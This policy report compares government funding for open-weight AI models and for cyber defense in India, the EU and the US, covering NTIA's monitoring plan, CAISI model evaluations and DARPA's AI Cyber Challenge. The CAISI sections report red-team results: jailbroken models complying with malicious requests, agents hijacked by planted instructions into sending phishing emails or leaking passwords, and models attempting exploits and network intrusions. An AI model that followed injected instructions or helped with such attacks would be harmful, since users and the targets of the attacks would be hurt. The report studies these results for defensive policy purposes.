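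The ministry's target for 2025–26 was a framework for ethical AI and eight Indian tools. The ministry told the committee that "many" of the mission's targets had been met, but did not say whether these were among them. The committee did not pursue the question. Its recommendation on the mission covers research spending, the cost of chips, and the power and water that data centers use, but not safety.

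The government also set up an AI Safety Institute under the mission. It has a "hub-and-spoke" design, with a central office and outside institutions that do much of the work. Chima told ThePrint that it was unclear how much the government had spent on the institute. The published breakdown has no separate line for it, and there is no public figure for spending on the safety component as a whole. The July 2026 summary mentions the institute but no model tests or publications by it, though a short summary could easily omit them. The more visible result is the India AI Governance Guidelines, which Lokmat Times describes as a national framework for safe AI with seven principles.

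### Cyber defense in other budget lines

Most of the ministry's spending on defense lies outside the AI mission. CERT-In, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, spent Rs 254.88 crore in 2024–25, more than its revised estimate. Another Rs 210.99 crore went to cybersecurity projects under a separate budget line. The two amounts together were about 24 times what the ministry spent on the mission that year. The gap narrowed in 2025–26, when spending through the end of December was Rs 481 crore on the two lines and Rs 257 crore on the mission.

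The government funded CERT-In before the mission existed, so CERT-In can't count as a new defense that came with Indian models. CERT-In told the committee that it had too few staff to handle new technologies and the rising number of incidents. The cybersecurity projects had a budget of Rs 759 crore in 2024–25 and spent less than a third of it. For 2026–27, the ministry requested Rs 1,500 crore for these projects and received Rs 790 crore.

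One small project connected the mission with policing. In October 2024, IndiaAI and the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre opened a competition for AI tools to sort citizens' cybercrime reports. The competition received 263 responses and was part of the mission's applications component, not its safety component.

India's government funded model building and safety work from the same budget, but none of its accounts of the IndiaAI Mission present the safety work as the answer to the risks of publishing weights. Its case for Indian models was that the country should not depend on foreign ones, and the failure of the deepfake detectors would not affect that case.

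### What the EU's AI Act lifts for open models

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 53 gives every provider of such a model four duties:

- to keep technical documentation on training and testing, and hand it to regulators on request;
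- to give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the training data.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open models from the duties to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 54 also exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it.

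To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. These requirements go beyond downloadable weights but, unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, don't include the training code. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licenses that forbid commercial use or restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so on this reading Llama doesn't qualify. A provider that charges for access to the model also loses the exemption.

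Open models lose the exemption entirely if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The provider must notify the Commission but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers of open models with systemic risk have the same duties as providers of closed ones. They must supply the documentation, and Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model, including through simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

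The threshold is a rough guide to danger. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which puts that model over the threshold. Outside estimates for DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, are well below it, though R1 was among the most capable open-weight models of its time.

Some duties also suit open models poorly because a provider cannot undo a release. After release, the duty to keep the model secure achieves little, as does the Commission's power under Article 93 to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, notes that compliance may be harder to ensure after an open release, so early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly.

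### OpenEuroLLM and the cybersecurity reserve

The EU also pays for open models. OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 research institutes, companies and supercomputing centers, started in February 2025 and aims to build open models for all the EU's official languages. Charles University in Prague leads it with AMD Silo AI, a Finnish AI company owned by the American chipmaker AMD. Its announced budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for deploying digital technology. That grant is roughly twice what Sarvam reportedly received for computing. The project runs for three years, so late 2026 is too early to judge it by its final models.

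The Cyber Solidarity Act came into force the same week the partners announced the project. It pays for a network of centers that detect cyberattacks across borders, for testing how well hospitals, power companies and other important services are prepared, and for the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. The reserve is help that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, buys in advance from private security companies. A government facing a serious attack on such a service can ask for a team to help contain it and restore the systems. If no one needs the help, ENISA can use the contracts for preparation, such as looking for security weaknesses.

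When the Commission proposed the law in April 2023, it put the cost of all these measures at €1.1 billion, with about two-thirds from the EU budget and the rest mainly from member states. Only some of the money was new, as the plan moved €100 million into cybersecurity from other parts of the Digital Europe Programme. ENISA had been offering governments similar help on a smaller scale since 2022. In August 2025 the Commission agreed to give ENISA €36 million over three years to run the reserve.

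| Program | Promised | Committed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million in total | €20.6 million from the EU | No figure found |
| Cyber Solidarity Act, all measures | €1.1 billion, about two-thirds from the EU | No total found | No figure found |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Part of the €1.1 billion | €36 million to ENISA over three years | No figure found |

It is unclear whether any government has yet called on the reserve in a real attack. An emergency service shouldn't be judged by how heavily it is used, but without figures for contracts and payments, outsiders can't tell how much help is available.

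OpenEuroLLM and the cyber defenses draw on the same EU fund, but nothing in the laws suggests that lawmakers saw them as parts of one policy. The AI Act justifies its open-source exemption on the grounds that open software contributes to research, innovation and economic growth. The Commission proposed the Cyber Solidarity Act in response to growing cyberattacks, including those that accompanied Russia's war against Ukraine. That law treats AI mainly as a tool for detecting such attacks and does not mention open-weight models.

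Where the AI Act addresses the risks of openness, it lets a company publish a very powerful model only after the company has tested it and reduced the risks at its own expense. These rules provide no public money for responding to attacks.

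## The 2024 US decision to monitor open models, and the money for testing

The United States linked openness to defense more directly than Britain, India or the EU did. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which instructed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. NTIA, which is part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its findings in July as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for now, but to monitor them so that it could act if the danger grew. It also acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity for this monitoring.

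### Weak evidence in both directions

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control.

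NTIA found little evidence that open models had made such harms more likely. It concluded that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than they could already find on the internet. It also doubted that a lack of information was the main obstacle to making them. The added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. NTIA thought open models might help most with phishing in the near term, but attackers could already download capable hacking tools for free.

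The benefits were as hard to measure as the risks. A security team can adapt an open model to its own network, and academics and non-profits can study a model they could not afford to train. NTIA did not decide whether the risks outweighed these benefits, because models were changing too quickly for anyone to extrapolate.

The order's definition was also a poor measure of a model's capability or risk. Meta's Llama 3 8B has too few parameters to qualify, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. People were already using models far below the threshold to make sexual images of children. NTIA therefore recommended that the government also consider a model's capabilities, training data and number of users.

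### Risk compared with what?

NTIA wanted to know how much danger an open release adds to the danger that would exist anyway. It called this the marginal risk, and counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater when the weights are widely available than when a company keeps them.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
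3. It comes from future open models, over and above those that developers have already released.

Suppose a new open model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The model fails the first condition if users can easily trick a closed model into giving the same explanation, the second if a search engine turns it up, and the third if an older open model already provides it.

The third condition reflects the fact that a ban can only affect later models, but it also makes restriction harder to justify with each release. Each model in a series could add only a little risk, even if the last is far more dangerous than the first. Foreign releases count too, so if a Chinese developer publishes a model that is good at hacking, an American company that publishes an equally good one adds little marginal risk under this test. NTIA acknowledged part of the problem, writing that the existence of unsafe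 systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release, too late to prevent the release. This was NTIA's main reason for wanting the government to test models continuously instead of waiting for outside research.

### From monitoring to action

NTIA considered two alternatives to monitoring. Restrictions would stop researchers from studying open models, might drive investment abroad, and might conflict with the First Amendment. They would also do little about models from countries without similar rules. Simply accepting or subsidizing openness would leave the government without the information to notice a new danger. NTIA also warned that the government might have to spend more on cyber defense if it left release unrestricted, with or without monitoring.

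The monitoring plan had three steps:

- **Collect evidence.** The government would test models and pay for outside research. It would encourage audits, or require them where the law allowed. For each risk it would choose warning signs and a threshold for each sign.
- **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the warning signs with the thresholds. They would also track the "policymaking runway", which is the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.
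- **Act if a model crosses a threshold.** The government could restrict access to some models, for instance by letting companies offer them only through their own servers. It could also act further along the path to harm, by restricting physical materials, improving phishing filters or limiting the reach of disinformation.

An appendix illustrates how this could work for weapons, using a grid based on how much education someone needs to build a weapon with AI help and how hard the materials are to get. Under the grid, if a person with a specialized master's degree could build the weapon and buy the materials from a specialist supplier without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the same person would need materials that the law already regulates heavily, the government should do nothing.

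In this example, a defense can replace a restriction on models until the models become too capable. If an average person could use a model to build the weapon and the government had already regulated the materials heavily, the only option left in the grid is to restrict models. NTIA presented the grid as an illustration and did not recommend its particular thresholds, but the grid is the clearest official account in these cases of how openness and defensive investment could depend on each other.

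NTIA did not estimate what monitoring would cost. It wrote that monitoring across many sectors would "likely require significant investment", and that a badly run program could waste money without reducing the risks much. It wanted the government to hire technical specialists, social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts, and pointed to a federal hiring drive that Biden's order had started, but its recommendations did not include a number of staff or a budget. The proposal was only advice to the president, and agencies would have needed instructions and, for most of it, an appropriation to carry it out.

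### Ten million dollars a year

The US AI Safety Institute was the most obvious place for the testing. It was a new unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and planned to test leading models before and after release. NTIA expected tests of closed models to be especially useful, because open models tended to match their abilities within months or years.

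President Trump revoked Biden's order, including the instruction that had led to NTIA's advice, on his first day in office in January 2025. The institute remained, and in June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The next month's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

The institute's funding stayed small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, its first year, and funded most agencies at about the previous year's level in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, Congress again appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts the allocation at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

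Members of Congress from both parties wanted to give the center more money. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities. He offered amendments to raise the figure to $100 million a year and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both. He conceded that nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding later.

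| Amount per year | Fiscal years | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 | Appropriation |
| $20 million | 2027–2032 | Authorization in a bill that a House committee approved |
| $100 million | 2027–2032 | Proposed authorization, withdrawn |

Only the first row is money that the center could spend.

The center also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then became acting director while keeping his own job. NIST itself had lost staff in 2025, when the administration dismissed many recently hired federal workers and paid others to resign, though it is unclear how many of them worked on AI testing. ABC News mentioned departures from the center but did not say how many.

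By October 2026 the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, and a White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The report does not indicate that money would move with the officials.

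In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. By then the center had already stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress had started asking why in August.

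### What CAISI measured

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese open-weight models between September 2025 and July 2026. Together they are the closest thing to the monitoring NTIA recommended.

| Model (developer) | Published | Weights already public? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | September 2025 | Yes | The best US model solved over 20 percent more cyber and software tasks |
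| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Yes, for five weeks | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | About eight months behind leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Yes, for a month | Similar to a US model six months older, and in cyber tasks to one four months older |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with UK AISI | July 2026 | No, due within days | Well below the leading US models in cyber tasks, above GLM-5.2 |

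For the first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The largest gaps were in security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also gave AI agents tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or handed over users' passwords.

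These results are a good reason for a business not to build a customer service agent on that model. They are less informative about deliberate misuse, since an attacker can remove the model's refusals. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight, so the evaluation was mainly a comparison between countries. Lutnick presented it that way, saying it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NTIA had wanted to know whether openness itself added risk, whichever country the model came from.

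The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also found that people downloaded the model from Hugging Face only a tenth as often in its first month as they had downloaded R1 in its first month. A capable model that few people use is probably less dangerous in the near term, though a capable attacker needs only one copy.

By the time it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) had a method for measuring the gap in time. It borrowed the method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

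*p* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is the logistic function, a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks, gives equal weight to five subject areas and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success.

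OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving, V4 Pro would succeed about once in 15 attempts. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, an American model that was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included two that developers were unlikely to have trained on. One of these was PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Both models scored above 90 percent on the mathematics tests, so those tests barely distinguished them. The eight-month figure depends on the choice of tasks, but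 the private tests make it more credible than the developer's figure.

The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. That fits the gap of four to seven months estimated by UK AISI, which ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

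GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI described these results as a lower bound on the model's potential for misuse, because it tried to get past the refusals only with prompts and did not test copies of the model with the refusals removed.

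CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but the public gets these models with the safeguards on. The stronger closed model may refuse to help an attacker who has no special access, so that attacker may gain more from an open model than the gap in ability suggests.

### Four days before the weights

Kimi K3 was the only one of these models that the governments assessed before its weights were public. Moonshot AI launched it on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

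They gave the model 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on this benchmark, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41.

The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and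 the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a well-defended company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights. The release shows that early testing cannot replace control over the developer. Neither government had authority over a company in Beijing, so the release is not evidence that they ignored a warning.

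### Did monitoring replace restriction?

American agencies carried out part of NTIA's plan. CAISI collected evidence and measured the runway more precisely than NTIA had proposed in 2024. But in its evaluations, CAISI compared models with one another without setting a threshold at which the government would act, and it announced no change to a rule, purchase or defense as a result of the findings. Agencies may have used the findings without publicizing it.

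Purchasing is the most plausible route. NIST reports that CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A finding that a model is easy to hijack could then keep it out of government systems, though the agreement doesn't show that an evaluation has stopped a purchase.

The US government may not have abandoned restrictions either. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) claims that in June 2026 the government banned global access to two of Anthropic's closed models a day before GLM-5.2 appeared. The claim is uncertain because the article gives a different release date for GLM-5.2 than CAISI does, and a security vendor republished it. If the account is right, the government restricted closed models it could control while anyone could download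 an open model with comparable cyber skills.

There is still a good case for evaluating models without the power to restrict them. CAISI gave companies an independent check on the claims of DeepSeek and Z.ai, and warned them about agents that attackers could easily hijack. If its measurements are right, defenders can also use them to estimate roughly how long they have before an ability in closed models reaches everyone. Early warning can be very valuable to a software company that needs time to fix flaws. The center's budget is also tiny compared with what the companies it tests spend.

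The main objection is that nobody can recall a released model, and most of the evaluations came too late to influence the release. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive. CAISI did not publish its evaluation of R1 until the end of September. Because the department already had the results, more money for testing would not have prevented this delay.

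NTIA's answer to the objection was to test closed models first and prepare in the time before open models caught up. This remains sensible, especially since no American restriction could have stopped DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing their models. But it only works if someone uses that time, and in cyber capability the gap is four months, which is short for a hospital or water utility that patches its systems slowly. Defenders also need to see the test results. CAISI no longer publishes them, so American utilities and hospitals have to rely more on UK AISI, private testers and developers.

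## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Early warning about what open models can do helps most when people can repair software quickly. From 2023 to August 2025, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a contest for automated systems that find and fix security flaws in open-source software without human help. Volunteers maintain much of this software, but banks, hospitals and utilities depend on it. ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research, joined in March 2024 and added to the prizes.

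Of the programs described so far, this one came closest to paying out what the government had promised. DARPA (2024) put the prizes at $29.5 million, which matches the sum of the published parts. DARPA set aside $7 million for small businesses in the opening phase, according to the copy of its announcement in Granted AI's directory. The seven finalists received $2 million each, and the top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives a total of $30.5 million, which may include money that DARPA added later to get the tools into use. None of these figures covers the cost of running the contest. Because most of the money rewarded results, little of it could go to failed projects, but the teams bore more risk than grant holders do.

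### From a crash to a repair

The contest's entries, which DARPA calls cyber reasoning systems, combine language models with older security tools. The most important older tool is a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it misbehave. Suppose a developer changes a program that unpacks archive files, and the new code lets a specially made archive write files outside its own folder. A typical system would respond in five steps:

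1. A language model reads the changed code and picks out suspicious functions.
2. The model writes a short script that generates an archive meant to trigger the flaw. If the archive nearly works, the fuzzer tries variations of it.
3. The system runs the program on the archive. If the program misbehaves, the archive is proof that the flaw is real.
4. A model looks for the cause and writes a patch, which is a change to the code.
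5. The system rebuilds the program, tries the same archive again and runs the project's own tests. If everything passes, it submits the patch.

Points in the final reflected how much work a submission would save the software's maintainers. A proof of a flaw earned up to two points and a patch up to six. Systems could earn up to one point for judging whether a warning from another security tool was genuine. Linking a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw earned up to seven points, but a wrong link lost up to seven. A last-minute submission got half the points of an immediate one, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

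The organizers had good reason to punish wrong answers. The curl project, whose software transfers data over the internet, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google sent them valid bug reports without fixes.

### The semifinal and the final

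The semifinal in August 2024 had 42 entrants. The organizers planted flaws in copies of five real programs: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika. A system could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which penalized systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. The organizers dropped this rule for the final.

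The final's scored round began in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The software included curl, the network analyzer Wireshark and programs that handle medical data.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 5 | 24 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
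| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 at first count, 25 in a later one |
| Prizes | $14 million | $8.5 million |

The final figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which the agency corrected after first reporting 70 planted flaws. The figures overstate what a defender would get from one system, because DARPA counted a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, reports finding 28 flaws, six of them real rather than planted.

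Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the contest's database and the code of all seven systems. They include members of three teams and of the company that ran the contest, so they had unusual access but also an interest in how the contest is seen. They nevertheless found that many of the planted flaws were not very hard to find. In a laboratory test, ordinary fuzzing without a language model found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs have to follow stricter formats. Six of the seven systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the language models.

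Reliability decided much of the ranking. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, followed by two security companies, New York's Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. The two runners-up were competitive early but stopped scoring partway through, perhaps because Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space and crashed their systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system that applied only well-known techniques but kept running would have finished in the top three.

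The weakest point was the quality of the patches. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the 63 flaws and proof of each one. Its patches for 53 of the flaws passed every automatic check, but experts who read them found that those for 20 were wrong. Some stopped a program from hanging by limiting how many times a loop could run, without fixing why it never ended. Another fixed a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better in the contest, with about 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong, but even at those rates a maintainer has to read every patch before accepting it.

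The reported number of real flaws varies by source and date. DARPA reported 18 on the day of the awards, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Woeste reports that specialists hired to check the findings reproduced 27 issues, some of which did not matter for security. For example, Apache POI, a document-processing project, warns users to expect errors when they open files, so an input that merely causes an error doesn't count as a flaw.

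### What $152 paid for

DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of about $152 per task, which it compared with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay for a bug report. According to the award ceremony slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" was any successful submission, including a correct verdict on someone else's warning. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and models during the final, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. This figure is probably too high for a single system, since several teams often fixed the same flaw and the total also paid for other work. But $152 is far too low for a finished repair, and neither figure includes two years of engineers' salaries or the experts who checked the results.

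Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000, or 23 percent. Most of the rest paid for the computers that ran fuzzers and rebuilt software, which a defender would need whether the models were open or closed.

### Open code, closed models

To compete in the final and accept prizes, each finalist had to publish its system under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. Four did so on 8 August 2025, the day of the awards, and the other three had done so by late September, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). DARPA did not name the individual licenses.

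These licenses cover the code that directs the models, not the models themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that about 94 percent of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest went to Google's Gemini and xAI. Theori mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Two teams fine-tuned open-weight models, but only one used them in the final, where a version of Meta's Llama helped pick out relevant code for the patching system. Spending on models would not include a model that a team ran on its own rented machines, so 94 percent may slightly overstate the closed share.

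The contest's design encouraged teams to use commercial models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final. During the rounds, the systems had no internet access except to approved commercial models and the resources needed to build the systems, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its system. Fine-tuning an open model was also expensive, and its results were less predictable than those from writing better instructions for a strong commercial model.

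The contest therefore fits this group of policies only in part. It fully qualifies as a defensive investment, but it supported open-source software and tools rather than open-weight models, which DARPA's accounts of the semifinal and final do not mention. It also began two years before the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed AI tools for cyber defense, so its prizes did not come from the plan.

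Some defenders can use only open models, for instance because they are not allowed to send their code to an outside company. The 2025 contest gave them little evidence that the published systems would work well with those models. They could still run the fuzzing components, which the teams 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse relied on to find flaws, but these write no patches and miss most flaws in Java. Theori's system would have lost more capability without a strong model, since most of its methods depended on one.

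Their position has probably improved since. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 in CAISI's cyber tests, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 six months after the contest ended. A defender with enough hardware can therefore download a model that is probably stronger at this work than the ones the finalists rented. The security company Forescout tested 50 models in 2026 and ranked Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as the two most capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. The open model DeepSeek 3.2 could handle basic tasks, and running all the tests on it cost less than 70 cents. Forescout sells security products, and its tests covered finding and exploiting flaws but not repairing them, so they are weak evidence about patches. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate track for open models in any future contest,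 which would measure the difference directly.

### Upkeep after the contest

The published systems were hard to reuse. Chin and colleagues examined all seven in early 2026 and called them "largely unusable outside their original teams", because each depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. The criticism was a little harsh, since Trail of Bits had released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop, and two other teams had published standalone versions. Chin and colleagues were also promoting a remedy, a free framework called OSS-CRS that lets people run and combine the systems on their own machines. By August, they had narrowed the criticism to "the majority" of the systems in the version of the paper they presented at a USENIX (2026) workshop.

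The OSS-CRS team used its framework to run a converted version of Team Atlanta's system on eight open-source projects and reported ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. The August version of the paper reports seven bugs, one of them serious, in six projects. By then the team had also converted parts of every finalist's system, so the framework does what the team promised, although on a small scale.

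The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed body within the Linux Foundation, has mostly taken over responsibility for upkeep from the government. It took in OSS-CRS in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*) and also hosts FuzzingBrain's system. The OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 percent were wrong despite passing automatic tests. OpenSSF therefore wants people to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. OSS-CRS can reduce the errors by collecting patches from several systems and choosing the one most likely to be correct.

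DARPA and ARPA-H added a modest $1.4 million in follow-on prizes for teams that used their systems on important real software, in steps of $10,000 up to $200,000 per team. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and received $830,000 by the time the program ended in March 2026. That is $10,000 per flaw. The unclaimed $570,000 suggests that teams lacked time or willing projects. Trail of Bits said it would spend part of its winnings on maintaining Buttercup, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported. AWS, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a larger sum, $12.5 million, to help open-source projects fix flaws, but did not earmark it for the contest's tools.

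### Who uses the tools

Open-source projects have benefited most. FuzzingBrain's team has reported 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest, and maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine of the flaws when Woeste wrote. A Trail of Bits repair effort had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, with 1,357 confirmed and 466 fixes accepted. It is unclear how much of that work relies on Buttercup. In all three efforts, the systems find flaws faster than maintainers accept fixes, as one would expect when many maintainers are volunteers.

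Newer commercial models have overtaken the contest in scale. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly and which had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems. The finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools are much cheaper and similarly effective. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude without noticing and get little useful information. The contest's systems carry a similar risk, since Chin and colleagues note that a single run without spending limits can cost more than $1,000 an hour, which would reach $50,000 in about two days. Theori also sells a commercial version of its system, so it has a financial interest in the comparison. No one appears to have tested the finalists' systems and Mythos on the same software with the same budget.

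Zhang and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. A stronger model could take over much of what the finalists built by hand, but it still reports flaws that don't exist and gives different answers on different runs, so it needs fuzzers and tests to check its work. Model makers are also building these security abilities into their models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it designed to find and patch flaws, with stricter safeguards against misuse (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

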